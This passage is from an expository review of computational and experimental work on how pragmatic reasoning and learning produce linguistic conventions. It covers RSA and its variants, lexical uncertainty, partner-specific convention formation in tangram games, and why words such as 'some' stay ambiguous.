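Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that α = 1 is the critical point for any number of equally likely meanings, if there are as many words as meanings, words have no cost and the lexicon contains no zeros. In their simulations with three meanings, expected utility rose with depth at α = 1.2 and fell at α = 0.9. *Emergence of Pragmatic Reasoning from Least-Effort Optimization*, a shorter paper by the same researchers, shows a fall even at about 0.955. The researchers suspect that earlier simulations missed the effect because the speakers in them chose almost at random from the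 start, so there was little utility to lose.

The result also explains why the recursion cannot select a convention. With three meanings and three words, there are six ways to give each meaning its own word, and when α is above 1, all six are equally high peaks of G. The recursion climbs G from a starting point set by the lexicon. If the lexicon favours no pairing, the starting point is a point between the peaks where G has no slope.

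Zaslavsky and colleagues also propose a variant called RD-RSA. It comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information a message must carry to keep errors acceptably small. Its speaker and listener minimise

F = I(M;U) − α · E[V]

where I(M;U) is the information that words carry about meanings. Since F equals H(U) − G, standard RSA differs in also favouring speakers who spread their choices evenly over all the words. The RD-RSA speaker's formula has one extra factor, the overall frequency with which the speaker used each word in the previous round.

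To show the difference, Zaslavsky and colleagues took a game about describing faces and added the word "friend", which fits every face. At α = 0.5, when informing the listener matters little, the standard RSA speaker uses all the words almost equally, while the RD-RSA speaker always says "friend". The RD-RSA speaker seems closer to how an indifferent person would behave. But RD-RSA does not break ties. With a neutral lexicon, its speaker may use one word more than another, but it uses each word equally often for every meaning.

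### How people reason in a reference game

Zaslavsky and colleagues compared both models with data from *Learning to Reason Pragmatically with Cognitive Limitations* (Vogel, Gomez Emilsson and colleagues, 2014). In the harder of two experiments, 180 people saw three pictures, such as a face with only a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with a hat and glasses. Each participant read a word from a speaker who could say only one word, then chose a picture.

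| Word | Right answer | Levels of inference | Participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hat" | hat and glasses | 0 | 95% |
| "moustache" | moustache only | 1 | 77% |
| "glasses" | glasses and moustache | 2 | 52% |

"Moustache" suggests the face with only a moustache, because a speaker who meant the other face with a moustache could have said "glasses". "Glasses" suggests the face without a hat, because "hat" would have identified the other face with glasses for certain. A listener who picked at random between the two faces with glasses would be right half the time, so most people probably gained little from the harder inference.

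Standard RSA correlated with people's choices at 0.98, using one round of reasoning and α = 0.9. RD-RSA reached 0.97 with five rounds and α = 1.2. The fit of both models generally improved over the first few rounds and then worsened. The word "glasses" helps to explain the later decline. At α = 1, the RSA listener's belief in the right face rises from 0.60 after one round to 0.69 after two and continues towards certainty, while people stayed near one half.

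These fits do not show whether people's α is above or below the critical point, since the estimate is 0.9 under one model and 1.2 under the other. The game also did not test whether people amplify a slight bias. Its lexicon contains zeros ("hat" is false of two faces), which allow RSA to sharpen some interpretations even when α is below 1.

It may be wrong to assume that everyone reasons to the same depth. In a dissertation on pragmatic inference, Mayn found that listeners may take an ambiguous utterance literally or read more into it, depending on how competent and cooperative they think the speaker is. They seem less willing to reason deeply about a speaker who might not have reasoned much.

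### Looking for an equilibrium

Some models focus on equilibria instead. In iterated best response, each agent repeatedly switches to the best response to the other's latest strategy. If the strategies stop changing, they form an equilibrium. These agents behave like RSA agents with an infinite α, so in the two-word example they turn a fit of 0.6 into a perfect code in one round.

In the game with the faces, Vogel and colleagues found that iterated best response does much better than people, solving even the "glasses" problem after two levels of recursion. They also trained small neural networks to play such games without explicit recursion when choosing. The networks got the "glasses" problem right 70 per cent of the time, closer to the 52 per cent that people achieved.

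Equilibrium is also too permissive a standard for predicting how people talk. Calling a blue object "purple" and a purple one "green" would be an equilibrium if both agents did it. Jacob, Farina and Andreas, in *Regularized Conventions*, therefore look for strategies that are close both to an equilibrium and to the way people normally use the words. Each agent maximises

expected payoff − λ · D(own strategy ‖ default semantics)

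The default semantics gives the probabilities with which people would usually produce or interpret each word. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Agents keep to ordinary usage when λ is large, but can adopt any code that works when λ is close to zero.

To find such strategies, each agent repeatedly calculates how well every option would do against the average of the other's past strategies, then favours the better options, weighted by the default semantics. RSA agents use the lexicon only at the start and respond only to the latest round. In Regularized Conventions, the default semantics constrains every round, so more rounds cannot move the agents arbitrarily far from ordinary usage. Jacob and colleagues report that an agent's average strategy stays within roughly 1/λ of the default.

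The model fits human judgements slightly better than RSA does. Across four reference tasks, its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.96, compared with 0.95 for RSA and RD-RSA and 0.74 for a literal listener. On the "complex" task, its correlation was 0.98 and RSA's was 0.95. However, Jacob and colleagues gave every model its best parameter settings for these data, so a gap of 0.01 is weak evidence of a better fit.

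They also took nearly 47,000 descriptions that people had used to pick out one of three colours, and kept some for a final test. In that test, Regularized Conventions identified the right colour 83.6 per cent of the time, RSA 83.4 per cent and a literal listener 83.3 per cent. The literal listener was a neural network that could already see all three colours, so the other models could add little.

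The model in Regularized Conventions also needs a tie-breaker. If the default semantics is neutral, the words have equal costs, and the meanings are equally likely, its updates never break the tie.

### Why costly expressions suggest unusual meanings

"I got the car to start" suggests that something was wrong with the car, while "I started the car" does not, although both sentences are true in the same situations. Listeners commonly take a longer expression to mean something less usual. Bergen and colleagues reduce this to a game with a short word costing 1 and a long word costing 2. The common meaning has a probability of ⅔ and the rare meaning has a probability of ⅓. Neither word has a meaning at the start.

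The best code uses the short word for the common meaning and the long word for the rare one, at an average cost of 1.33. The reverse code is also an equilibrium, with an average cost of 1.67, and so is using the short word for everything. Yet Bergen and colleagues found that people adopted the efficient code in games with three words and three meanings that they played only once.

Standard RSA cannot explain why listeners take the long word to mean the rare meaning, because the two words have the same literal meaning. At α = 3, the speaker says the short word about 95 per cent of the time for both meanings. The long word is therefore equally unlikely for either meaning, so a listener who hears it keeps the prior probability of ⅓ for the rare one.

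Bergen and colleagues consider several other explanations. Calling the efficient code a focal point does not explain why it is salient. Evolutionary models explain how a population could reach the code over time, but not how two people could find it immediately. Some versions of iterated best response reach the code through a special rule for interpreting words that a perfectly rational speaker would never use. That rule never applies in RSA, where speakers use every word at least occasionally. A related model reaches the code by assuming that speakers with no good options choose more randomly. This assumption would also work in RSA, but Bergen and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested it.

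They propose that the listener is unsure which lexicon the speaker has in mind. Each word might be used for only the common meaning, only the rare one, or either. This gives nine possible lexica, which the listener considers equally likely. The listener works out what a speaker would say under each lexicon and averages the results.

Two of the nine lexica show how this breaks the tie. In both, the short word can mean either thing. With α = 4:

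- If the long word means only the rare meaning, a speaker who wants to convey that meaning uses the long word about 60 per cent of the time. The short word would probably mislead the listener, so precision is worth the extra cost.
- If the long word means only the common meaning, a speaker who wants to convey that meaning uses the long word only about 8 per cent of the time. The short word already makes the listener think of the common meaning, so precision adds little.

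A listener who hears the long word and averages over all nine lexica raises the probability of the rare meaning from 0.33 to 0.38. Further rounds of ordinary RSA reasoning raise it to 0.62 and then 0.98. Bergen and colleagues report that the long word becomes associated with the rare meaning whenever α is greater than 1. Regularized Conventions also predicts the efficient code, but it needs no set of possible lexica because costs and frequencies enter directly into the payoffs that its agents maximise.

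The lexical uncertainty explanation requires both that the words differ in cost and that the meanings differ in frequency. If the two words have the same cost, or the two meanings are equally common, the effects of the nine lexica cancel out and the listener learns nothing from either word. Lexical uncertainty therefore lets agents use differences that they ignore in standard RSA, but it cannot lead them to favor one of two equally good codes.

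Differences in what speakers know can also break a tie. "Some or all of the students passed" has the same literal meaning as "some of the students passed", but it suggests that the speaker does not know whether all of them did. Bergen and colleagues tested this with a story about Laura, who received ten letters and may not have had time to open them all. More people concluded that she had opened all ten when she said that "some" of the letters contained cheques than when she said "some or all" of them did.

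Their model explains the difference by including two lexicons. In the first, "some" means "some but not all" and "some or all" keeps its wider meaning. In the second, these meanings are reversed. A speaker who knows that not all the students passed says "some" under either lexicon, because it is shorter. A speaker who does not know whether all of them passed must avoid whichever expression rules out "all", and so says "some or all" under the first lexicon. The listener therefore associates the longer expression with a speaker who does not know, even when knowing and not knowing are equally likely beforehand.

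## How does an agreement between two partners become a convention of a community?

Agents who cannot choose between two equally good codes by reasoning can still learn from a lucky guess. Urn learners become more likely to repeat the guess. Bayesian learners treat each exchange as evidence about what words mean to their partner, and use the RSA rules to work out how strong it is.

### Learning a lexicon that doesn't exist yet

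In *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, Smith, Goodman and Frank (2013) point out a difficulty in combining RSA with learning. A fully rational speaker who knows that the listener is unsure of the lexicon would adapt to the listener's beliefs and ignore their own knowledge of the lexicon. The speaker's words would then give the listener no evidence to learn the lexicon from.

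Smith and colleagues avoid this by making their agents slightly irrational. Each agent assumes that there is one correct lexicon and that everyone else knows it, though the agent itself does not. After seeing which words a speaker used for which meanings, a listener therefore believes

P(lexicon | data) ∝ P(lexicon) · S(w₁|m₁, lexicon) · S(w₂|m₂, lexicon) · …

where S is the RSA speaker's probability of choosing that word under that lexicon. The speaker learns from the listener's guesses in the same way, using the pragmatic listener's probabilities.

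A small example shows how this breaks a tie. Suppose both agents consider only two lexicons. In lexicon A, word a fits meaning 1 with a value of 0.6 and meaning 2 with a value of 0.4, while word b has values of 0.4 and 0.6. Lexicon B swaps the two words' values. The agents initially consider A and B equally likely, and α is 3, as in the simulations by Smith and colleagues.

1. The speaker wants to convey meaning 1 and happens to say a. The listener happens to guess meaning 1.
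2. A speaker who knew the lexicon would say a for meaning 1 with probability 0.77 under A and 0.23 under B. The listener's belief in A therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.77.
3. A listener who knew the lexicon would guess meaning 1 with the same two probabilities, so the speaker's belief in A also rises to 0.77.
4. If meaning 1 comes up again, the speaker now says a with probability 0.86. A listener who hears a guesses meaning 1 with probability 0.65.

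The chance of success in the next round is 0.61, whereas one success raised it only to 0.51 for the urn learners. Each success here is evidence about a whole lexicon, so a success with word a also makes the agents more likely to use word b for meaning 2.

If the listener had wrongly guessed meaning 2, the feedback would have raised the listener's belief in A, because the speaker used the word a for meaning 1. But the speaker would have seen the listener take a to mean 2, which is evidence for B. The agents would then hold opposite beliefs, and their chance of success would fall to 0.39. In the simulations, which allow many more lexicons, unlucky early guesses sometimes led agents to contradictory beliefs, but they generally recovered. Most pairs quickly rose above chance and moved towards one word for each meaning. Smith and colleagues describe the agents' initial belief in a shared lexicon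 as a superstition that becomes correct because both act on it.

Learning can also turn a pragmatic inference into a literal meaning. As in the model by Bergen and colleagues, uncertainty about the lexicon gives agents a slight initial tendency to use an easier word for a common meaning and a harder one for a rare meaning. Their partners wrongly assume that they know the lexicon, and so treat this tendency as evidence of what the words mean. After 30 exchanges, Smith and colleagues tested what agents would do if both meanings were equally common, so that the original reason for the tendency was gone. Nearly 70 per cent of pairs still used the easier word for the meaning that had been common, and fewer than 20 per cent did the reverse. The inference from "some" to "not all" is less likely to become part of the literal meaning. A learner who only hears "some" used for "some but not all" can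 explain that use by RSA reasoning and still believe that the literal meaning includes "all".

### Partners and communities

An agent with a single lexicon for everybody has no way to represent a private joke. People often have words that work with one partner only, and psychologists call such an agreement a conceptual pact. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, propose a model with two levels, called CHAI (continual hierarchical adaptation through inference). It has three main quantities:

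- Θ describes the community, including how widely people share each word's meaning.
- φₖ is the lexicon of one partner, k, drawn from the distribution that Θ describes.
- Dₖ is the record of exchanges with that partner. Each entry contains the intended meaning, the word and the listener's choice.

After talking to partner k, the agent updates its beliefs about both levels together:

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ | Θ) · P(Θ)

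The first factor measures how well a possible lexicon explains the partner's behaviour. A listener calculates it from the RSA speaker's probability of choosing the word, and a speaker calculates it from the literal listener's probability of choosing the meaning. Recent exchanges count for more. In most of the simulations, each step back in time reduces an exchange's weight by a fifth, so early misunderstandings gradually lose influence. The second factor favours lexicons that are common in the community, and the third is the agent's prior belief about the community.

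The agent obtains its beliefs about the partner by summing over every possible community, and its beliefs about the community by summing over every possible lexicon for each partner it has met:

P(φₖ | Dₖ) = ∫ P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) dΘ

P(Θ | D) = ∫ P(φ, Θ | D) dφ

Here φ stands for all the partners' lexicons and D for all the exchanges with them. The agent then uses the updated Θ to form expectations about the next stranger.

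To choose words and meanings, agents average over their uncertainty about the current partner:

S(w|m) ∝ exp(α · E[U(w, m, φₖ)])

L(m|w) ∝ exp(α · E[log S₁(w|m, φₖ)])

E is the average over the agent's beliefs about φₖ, and S₁ is the RSA speaker who uses lexicon φₖ. U is the usual RSA utility under that lexicon.

Statisticians call this arrangement partial pooling. Pooling here means combining data from different partners, whereas in a signalling game it means using one signal for several meanings. Hawkins and colleagues compare partial pooling with two simpler models. Under complete pooling, the agent has one lexicon for everyone and ignores who said what, like an urn learner with one set of urns for all partners. Under no pooling, the agent learns about each partner separately and carries nothing over, like an urn learner with a new set of urns for each partner.

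Suppose an agent thinks the share of people who use a word for meaning 1 is equally likely to be anything from none to all. It then meets several partners and becomes certain that each uses the word this way. The table shows the probability it then assigns to the next partner doing the same.

| Earlier partners who used the word for meaning 1 | No pooling | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
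| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |

With partial pooling, an agent recognises that one partner's usage might be a personal quirk. Three partners are unlikely to share a quirk by coincidence, so the agent comes to expect the same usage from new partners. How fast this expectation rises depends on how much the agent expects people to differ. Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations*, tested an earlier version of the model with a different prior. Their simulated listener's accuracy fell back almost to chance with a second partner, but started at about 75 per cent with a fourth.

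### Why descriptions get shorter

Psychologists study conceptual pacts with repeated reference games, in which the same pictures come up many times. In a classic example from the 1960s, players gradually shortened "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" to "martini". Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, ran a large version online and analysed 83 pairs. Both partners saw the same twelve tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. One partner used a chat box to describe a highlighted figure, and the other clicked on the figure they thought was being described. Both then saw the correct answer. Each figure came up once per round for six rounds.

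Descriptions became much shorter, and listeners needed less help. In the first round 75 per cent of listeners sent at least one message, often a question, but only 4 per cent did in the last round. Speakers shortened a description more if the listener had chosen correctly the last time that figure came up. This effect was specific to the figure, since a correct choice for one figure did not shorten the description of the next.

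When speakers dropped several words at once, the words tended to belong to the same phrase, as if speakers had started with several descriptions and discarded the spare ones. They were most likely to keep nouns and words they had initially used for only one figure. Speakers still used the most distinctive word from their first description in the last round about 24 to 31 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for a word picked at random.

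Different pairs began with similar descriptions but ended with different names. For one figure, some pairs settled on "ghost", others on "angel" or "flying". Within a pair, the wording changed less and less. The names were thus arbitrary and became stable, as Lewis's account of convention requires. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman could not tell why the pairs differed. Speakers may have chosen at random among names they found equally good, as simulated agents do, or they may have had different favourites from the start.

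The hierarchical model explains the shortening as a change in the value of caution. In a simulation by Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, the speaker thinks that each of two words has a 55 per cent chance of meaning the right object to the listener and a 45 per cent chance of meaning the wrong one. A speaker who uses one word therefore runs a 45 per cent risk of misleading the listener. If the speaker uses both, there are three possibilities:

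- Both words point to the right object (30 per cent).
- Both words point to the wrong object (20 per cent).
- The words contradict each other, and the listener ignores them (50 per cent).

RSA's logarithmic utility penalises a confident mistake much more than an uninformative message, so the longer description is worth the extra effort. When it succeeds, the speaker becomes more confident about both words. Eventually either word is enough on its own, and the speaker drops one to save effort. Across 1,000 simulated pairs, the average length fell from about 1.5 words to about 1. These agents had only four words and could combine at most two, so the simulation reproduces the direction of the human results but not their detail.

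### What happens when the partner changes

In a 1992 experiment, Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark replaced the listener with a newcomer after six rounds of a reference game. As Hawkins, Franke and colleagues recount, speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again. A model with complete pooling cannot explain the return to long descriptions, because a speaker who ignores the partner's identity would keep using the short names. A model with no pooling can explain it, but predicts the same full reset with every later partner. A model with partial pooling predicts a large reset at first and smaller ones as the speaker meets more people who use the same names.

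An earlier experiment with drawings instead of words had found tentative evidence of this pattern, but in only four groups of eight people. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recruited 92 people online and divided them into 23 networks of four. Each person played 16 trials with each of the three others in turn, using the same four tangrams throughout. Partners took turns as speaker, and a coloured avatar identified the current partner.

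The changes in length matched partial pooling. With the same partner, descriptions became roughly 17 per cent shorter from one round to the next. They grew by about half when the partner changed, but people's first descriptions to each new partner were roughly 18 per cent shorter than their first descriptions to the previous partner. Listeners showed a similar pattern in the 2020 analysis of the same experiment. Their accuracy improved over the rounds with each partner, and they started better with each new one. Their accuracy also dropped when the partner changed, though the evidence for the drop was weak.

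The content of the descriptions also spread. At first, people in different pairs of the same network often used different words for a figure. By the third partner, even people who were not playing with each other had more words in common. In simulations with no pooling, this overlap stayed near chance. Complete pooling produced the overlap, but agents kept using their first partner's words, so agreement within pairs fell from 99 to 85 per cent after the first change of partner. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues found no such fall among people, but with only 23 networks they could have missed a small one.

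It is less clear whether communities develop different kinds of conventions from isolated pairs. *Instituting interaction* describes an experiment in which people had to tell each other their positions in a maze. Groups whose members kept changing partners were more likely than fixed pairs to adopt an abstract system of coordinates, which worked in mazes of any shape. But Atkinson, Mills and Smith, in *Social Group Effects on the Emergence of Communicative Conventions and Language Complexity*, found no evidence that communicating with more people made conventions easier for outsiders to understand. The two results are compatible because a convention can be abstract without being obvious to outsiders.

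### How context makes words more or less specific

Most people have a word for "tree" but no names for the individual trees in their street, because they rarely need to tell them apart in conversation. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues tested whether the need to tell things apart also shapes people's words within a single game. The eight objects in the game were squares in different shades of red and blue, and circles with different kinds of stripes and spots. Pairs of people started with 16 meaningless words, such as "niwa", and could send only one word at a time. In the "fine" condition, the target always appeared with the object most similar to it, such as a light blue square with a dark blue one. In the "coarse" condition, the most similar object never appeared, so one word for both blue squares was enough. The "mixed" condition switched between the two at random.

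The model predicts different vocabularies in the fine and coarse conditions because listeners consider what else a speaker could have meant. If a speaker uses a word for the light blue square while the dark blue one is in view, the word probably doesn't cover both. If the dark blue square is absent, a wide meaning and a narrow one fit the evidence equally well, so a prior in favour of small vocabularies makes the wide meaning more probable. At the end of the simulations, 79 per cent of the words in the fine condition referred to a single object, compared with 9 per cent in the coarse condition.

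People's vocabularies differed in the same way. After 96 trials, participants marked which objects each word could refer to.

| Condition | Average number of different words used in a round | Average number of words that covered two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Mixed | 7.9 | 0.47 |
| Fine | 8.3 | 0.04 |

The most common vocabulary had four words in the coarse condition, for red, blue, striped and spotted, and eight in the fine condition, one for each object. The mixed condition was much closer to the fine one, which suggests that people develop specific words even if they only sometimes need them. People in the fine and mixed conditions took longer to coordinate than the model predicted. These results exclude 29 of the 127 pairs because their accuracy was still below 75 per cent near the end, but including them did not substantially change the results.

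People may keep using a specific name for something after they no longer need to be so specific. In an experiment by Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark, speakers who had called an object "the shoe" switched to "the pennyloafer" when other shoes appeared beside it. Many continued to say "the pennyloafer" after the other shoes were gone, though "the shoe" would again have been enough. A standard RSA speaker, which has no memory of earlier exchanges, would have gone back to the shorter name.

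### Would simpler explanations do as well?

Practice at describing tangrams would explain why descriptions become shorter and listeners more accurate, but not why both changes partly reverse with a new partner. An experiment cited by Hawkins, Franke and colleagues also suggests that practice alone isn't enough to shorten descriptions. People repeatedly described the same figures for an imaginary partner who would read the descriptions later. Their descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer.

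It is harder to rule out that people improve with practice but learn about each partner separately. This explanation predicts both a reset with each new partner and a gradual improvement from one partner to the next. *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (Mohan and Biro, 2026) shows that experience can help without transferring a convention. In its game, pairs had to choose matching colours and developed arbitrary rankings of them. When an experienced player joined a beginner, the new pair formed a ranking sooner, but it was not the experienced player's old one. The best evidence against this explanation in the tangram experiment is therefore that people within a network came to share names while different networks chose different ones, which neither practice nor separate learning about each partner would produce.

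Priming, the tendency to reuse words one has recently heard or said, would explain why partners use the same expressions. It does not explain why they shorten them, since a long description should prime another long description. It also does not explain why speakers shorten their descriptions even when the listener cannot speak and can only show whether the choice was correct.

Plain reinforcement accounts for more of the results, since urn learners also settle on arbitrary, stable codes whose form depends on early luck. But rewarding a long description makes that description more likely, so reinforcement alone does not explain why descriptions get shorter. Some modellers have added a fixed chance of dropping a random word, but this does not fit the finding that whole phrases disappear together after a success. Plain reinforcement also does not predict that a signal's meaning can reverse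 from one trial to the next, as Misyak and colleagues observed.

The effect of context is weaker evidence for Bayesian learning. A word that covers both blue squares often fails when both are present, so rewards alone would push people towards more specific words. Some reinforcement models also weaken a word's links to other objects whenever it succeeds with one. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues acknowledge that this works much like their listener's reasoning about what the speaker didn't say.

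### Do speakers keep a model of each partner?

In the hierarchical model, agents have separate beliefs about each partner's lexicon. Some psychologists think ordinary memory can produce the same behaviour. *Stick or Switch* calls this account minimalist. On this account, people reuse a label because it is fresh in their minds, and they come to associate it with the person who was there. When they see that person again, they remember the label without reasoning about what the person knows.

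*The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* discusses an experiment whose results can be explained in two ways. Speakers described tangrams to one partner for four rounds, to a second partner for four more, and then to the first again. They hedged their descriptions when the second partner arrived, but returned smoothly to the old labels when the first came back, even though they had used other labels more recently. The speakers may have remembered which description they shared with the first partner. Or the tangram and the partner's presence may together have cued their memory of the old label.

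Kronmüller and Barr (2015), in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, combined the results of ten experiments on how listeners use earlier descriptions. They found three separate effects and concluded that common ground, the knowledge that partners know they share, accounts for only a minor part of how listeners use these descriptions. This finding supports the sceptics, but it concerns how people understand words, while the evidence about shortening comes from how they choose them. The memory account also has problems. *The Influence of Partner-Specific Memory Associations on Picture Naming* reports a failed attempt to replicate an experiment in which a particular partner's presence had affected how people named pictures. According to *Understanding perspective-taking in multiparty conversations* (2025), there is evidence for both self-centred processing and early use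 of common ground, and the results often depend on an experiment's design.

Success in a reference game cannot show whether speakers model their partners or rely on memories of them. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that language models can succeed without forming agreements specific to a partner. The two accounts are also compatible. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues present their model as a description of the problem people solve, and suggest that memories tied to particular partners could be part of how they solve it. Exact Bayesian updating would soon become unmanageable with a vocabulary of realistic size. A sharper test would separate what a partner knows from what the speaker has done with that partner. For example, a speaker could be told that a stranger has already learned a short label from somebody else. A speaker who models partners should use the label at once,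 while one who relies on memories of that person would have none to retrieve.

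## Do pragmatic speakers end up with exact words or ambiguous ones?

In Lewis's signalling systems, every meaning has its own signal. Many words in natural languages don't work like this. "Bat" can refer to an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and "some of the students passed" is literally true even if all of them did. Brochhagen cites Noam Chomsky's view that so much ambiguity suggests language isn't well designed for communication. RSA offers a more favourable explanation, which is that words don't need to be exact if listeners can work out what the speaker meant. This explains how a community could manage with ambiguous words, but not why it would end up with them.

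### A contest between lexicons

"Some" usually conveys "some but not all", so it could have come to mean that literally. Brochhagen, Franke and van Rooij (2018), in *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, ask why it hasn't. Their agents talk about three equally likely situations, in which none, some but not all, or all of a group have a property. They have three words, each with one of six possible literal meanings, which makes 6³ = 216 possible lexicons. Each agent uses its lexicon either literally or pragmatically, so there are 432 types of agent.

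Literal speakers choose at random among the words that are true. Pragmatic speakers choose the word that would best guide a literal listener, and pragmatic listeners reason about a literal speaker. Agents know only their own lexicon and act as if everyone shared it.

Three kinds of lexicon matter most. The table shows how often two agents of the same type understand each other when α is 20, a value at which speakers rarely make mistakes.

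| Lexicon | Meanings of the three words | Success if literal | Success if pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none; some but not all; all | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loose | none; some and possibly all; all | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Useless | all; all; all | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Pragmatic agents with the loose lexicon do slightly worse than agents with the exact one because their listeners reason for only one round. A literal speaker who means "all" says "some" half the time, so a listener who hears "some" gives "some but not all" a probability of only two thirds.

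The exact and loose lexicons each come in six versions, because the three meanings can be matched with the three words in any order. Agents with different versions misunderstand each other. Most linguists think English speakers use "some" like the pragmatic agents with a loose lexicon, so Brochhagen and colleagues asked when one of the six types of pragmatic agent with a loose lexicon would take over.

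### How the population changes

Each generation has two steps. In the first, types spread according to how well they communicate with the current population, as in the replicator dynamics. In the second, new agents learn by watching. A learner sees a few words used by one agent, together with the meanings that agent had in mind, and infers both the lexicon and whether the agent is literal or pragmatic. The share of type i in the next generation is

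x′ᵢ = Σⱼ Qⱼᵢ · xⱼ · fⱼ / f̄

where xⱼ is the current share of type j, fⱼ is its communicative success and f̄ is the average success. Qⱼᵢ is the probability that someone who learns from type j becomes type i. Learners use Bayes' rule, then adopt a type with probability

P(adopt i | data) ∝ [P(i) · P(data | i)]^γ

When γ is 1, learners adopt each type with a probability equal to their degree of belief in it, but as γ grows large they nearly always adopt the type they find most likely.

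The prior P(i) favours simple lexicons. Brochhagen and colleagues measure the complexity of a meaning by the number of steps needed to build it from basic relations between sets. "All" scores 3, "some" and "none" score 4, and "some but not all" scores 8. Under their formula, learners initially consider a loose lexicon 7/3 times as likely as an exact one. The useless lexicon has the highest prior because it uses only the simplest meaning.

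### Selection, learning and both together

Selection alone favours exact words. After 50 generations without learning errors, the most common type had an exact lexicon in 913 of 1,000 simulated populations, and was pragmatic with a loose lexicon in only 11. Among the 913, the most common type was literal in 454 and pragmatic in 459. Pragmatic reasoning hardly helps or hurts agents whose words are already exact.

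Learning alone favours loose words, at least if learners tend to adopt the likeliest type. With γ at 5, the most common type was pragmatic with a loose lexicon in all 1,000 populations. A literal speaker with an exact "some" and a pragmatic speaker with a loose "some" say almost the same things, so a learner cannot tell them apart by watching them. The learner's choice therefore depends on the prior, which favours the loose lexicon. If these were the only two possibilities, a learner would adopt the loose lexicon 70 per cent of the time with γ = 1 and 99 per cent of the time with γ = 5.

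A population that only learns doesn't arrive at a convention. All six versions of the loose lexicon survived in roughly equal shares, because learners faced no penalty for failing to understand their neighbours. When selection and learning act together, the versions compete and one can come to dominate, but only if α and γ are both high. When both are low, speakers' choices reveal little about their lexicons, so learners rely on the prior and the useless lexicon does well.

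*Learning biases may prevent lexicalization of pragmatic inferences* (Brochhagen, Franke and van Rooij, 2016) reports exact proportions for a smaller model by the same researchers. The model has two meanings ("some but not all" and "all"), two words, 12 types of agent and an α of 50. The researchers varied how strongly learners were biased against words that mean only "some but not all". The table gives the average proportions after 20 generations.

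| How much less likely learners initially consider an exact lexicon | Pragmatic agents with a loose "some" | Agents with an exact "some" |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 25% | 45% |
| 2.5% less likely | 33% | 39% |
| 4.5% less likely | 38% | 35% |
| 42.5% less likely | 91% | 2% |

Literal agents with a loose "some" were never more than 5 per cent of agents, so simplicity helps only those who can compensate for the loose meaning by reasoning. Most of the remaining agents had a lexicon that reverses the English pattern, with one word for "some but not all" and another that is true of both "some but not all" and "all". Without the bias towards simplicity, this lexicon did about as well as the English one.

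The 91 per cent depends partly on how agents learn. In this version, learners were also more likely to adopt types that were already common. When they learned only from a parent, the bias still favoured the loose "some", but populations remained more mixed.

In the larger model, too, agents with an exact "some" often persist alongside a majority with a loose one. The two groups understand each other about 94 per cent of the time if they use the same words for corresponding meanings, so selection does little to remove the minority. Experiments have found a similar division among people, with one group consistently accepting "some" where "all" would also be true and another rejecting it. Brochhagen and colleagues leave open whether their model explains this division.

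### When ambiguity saves effort

Words in that model cost nothing to say, so ambiguity can win only by being easier to learn. Peloquin, Goodman and Frank (2019), in *The interactions of rational, pragmatic agents lead to efficient language structure*, consider a different advantage, which is that speakers can reuse easy words. They measure the effort of conveying meaning m with word w in context c as

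effort = −log₂ P(w|c) − log₂ L(m|w, c)

The first term is the speaker's effort, which is low for words that are easy to produce. The second is the listener's effort, which is low if the listener finds the right meaning likely. Averaged over everything speakers say, the sum is the cross-entropy between the speaker's and the listener's probabilities for pairs of words and meanings. This cross-entropy is small for an efficient lexicon.

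Suppose there are two meanings and two words, a short word with a probability of 0.75 and a long word with a probability of 0.25. The short word then takes the speaker 0.42 bits of effort and the long one 2 bits. In an exact lexicon, the short word has meaning 1 and the long word has meaning 2. In an ambiguous lexicon, the short word has both meanings.

| Contexts | Average effort with the exact lexicon | Average effort with the ambiguous lexicon |
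|---|---|---|
| One context, where meaning 1 comes up 90% of the time | 0.57 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Two equally common contexts, where meaning 1 comes up 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other | 1.21 bits | 0.88 bits |

With only one context, an exact lexicon can pair the short word with the common meaning. If different meanings are common in different contexts, an exact lexicon can't do this in all of them, but an ambiguous short word can stand for whichever meaning the context makes likely.

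Peloquin and colleagues tested this in 2,000 simulations with four words and four meanings, choosing the probabilities at random each time. They checked every lexicon in which each word had a meaning and each meaning had a word. The most efficient lexicon contained an ambiguous word more often as the number of contexts rose from one to four. The best lexicon was always ambiguous when they counted only the speaker's effort and never ambiguous when they counted only the listener's. These results concern the best possible lexicon, which a population of learners might never find, and the simulated agents always knew which context they were in.

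In a second set of simulations, listeners had to infer the topic from the conversation. Speakers could use two ambiguous words or four exact ones that took more effort to produce. Speakers who kept track of what the listener could have inferred avoided the ambiguous words at first and used them more as the conversation went on, much as a journalist might name a politician before writing "he". Speakers who considered the listener but ignored the conversation so far avoided ambiguous words throughout, while speakers who ignored the listener used them at a constant rate. Speakers in the tangram games also came to use shorter expressions, but there the partners had become surer of what the words meant, whereas in these simulations the meanings stay fixed and only the topic becomes clearer.

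### Does the loose "some" need a bias towards simplicity?

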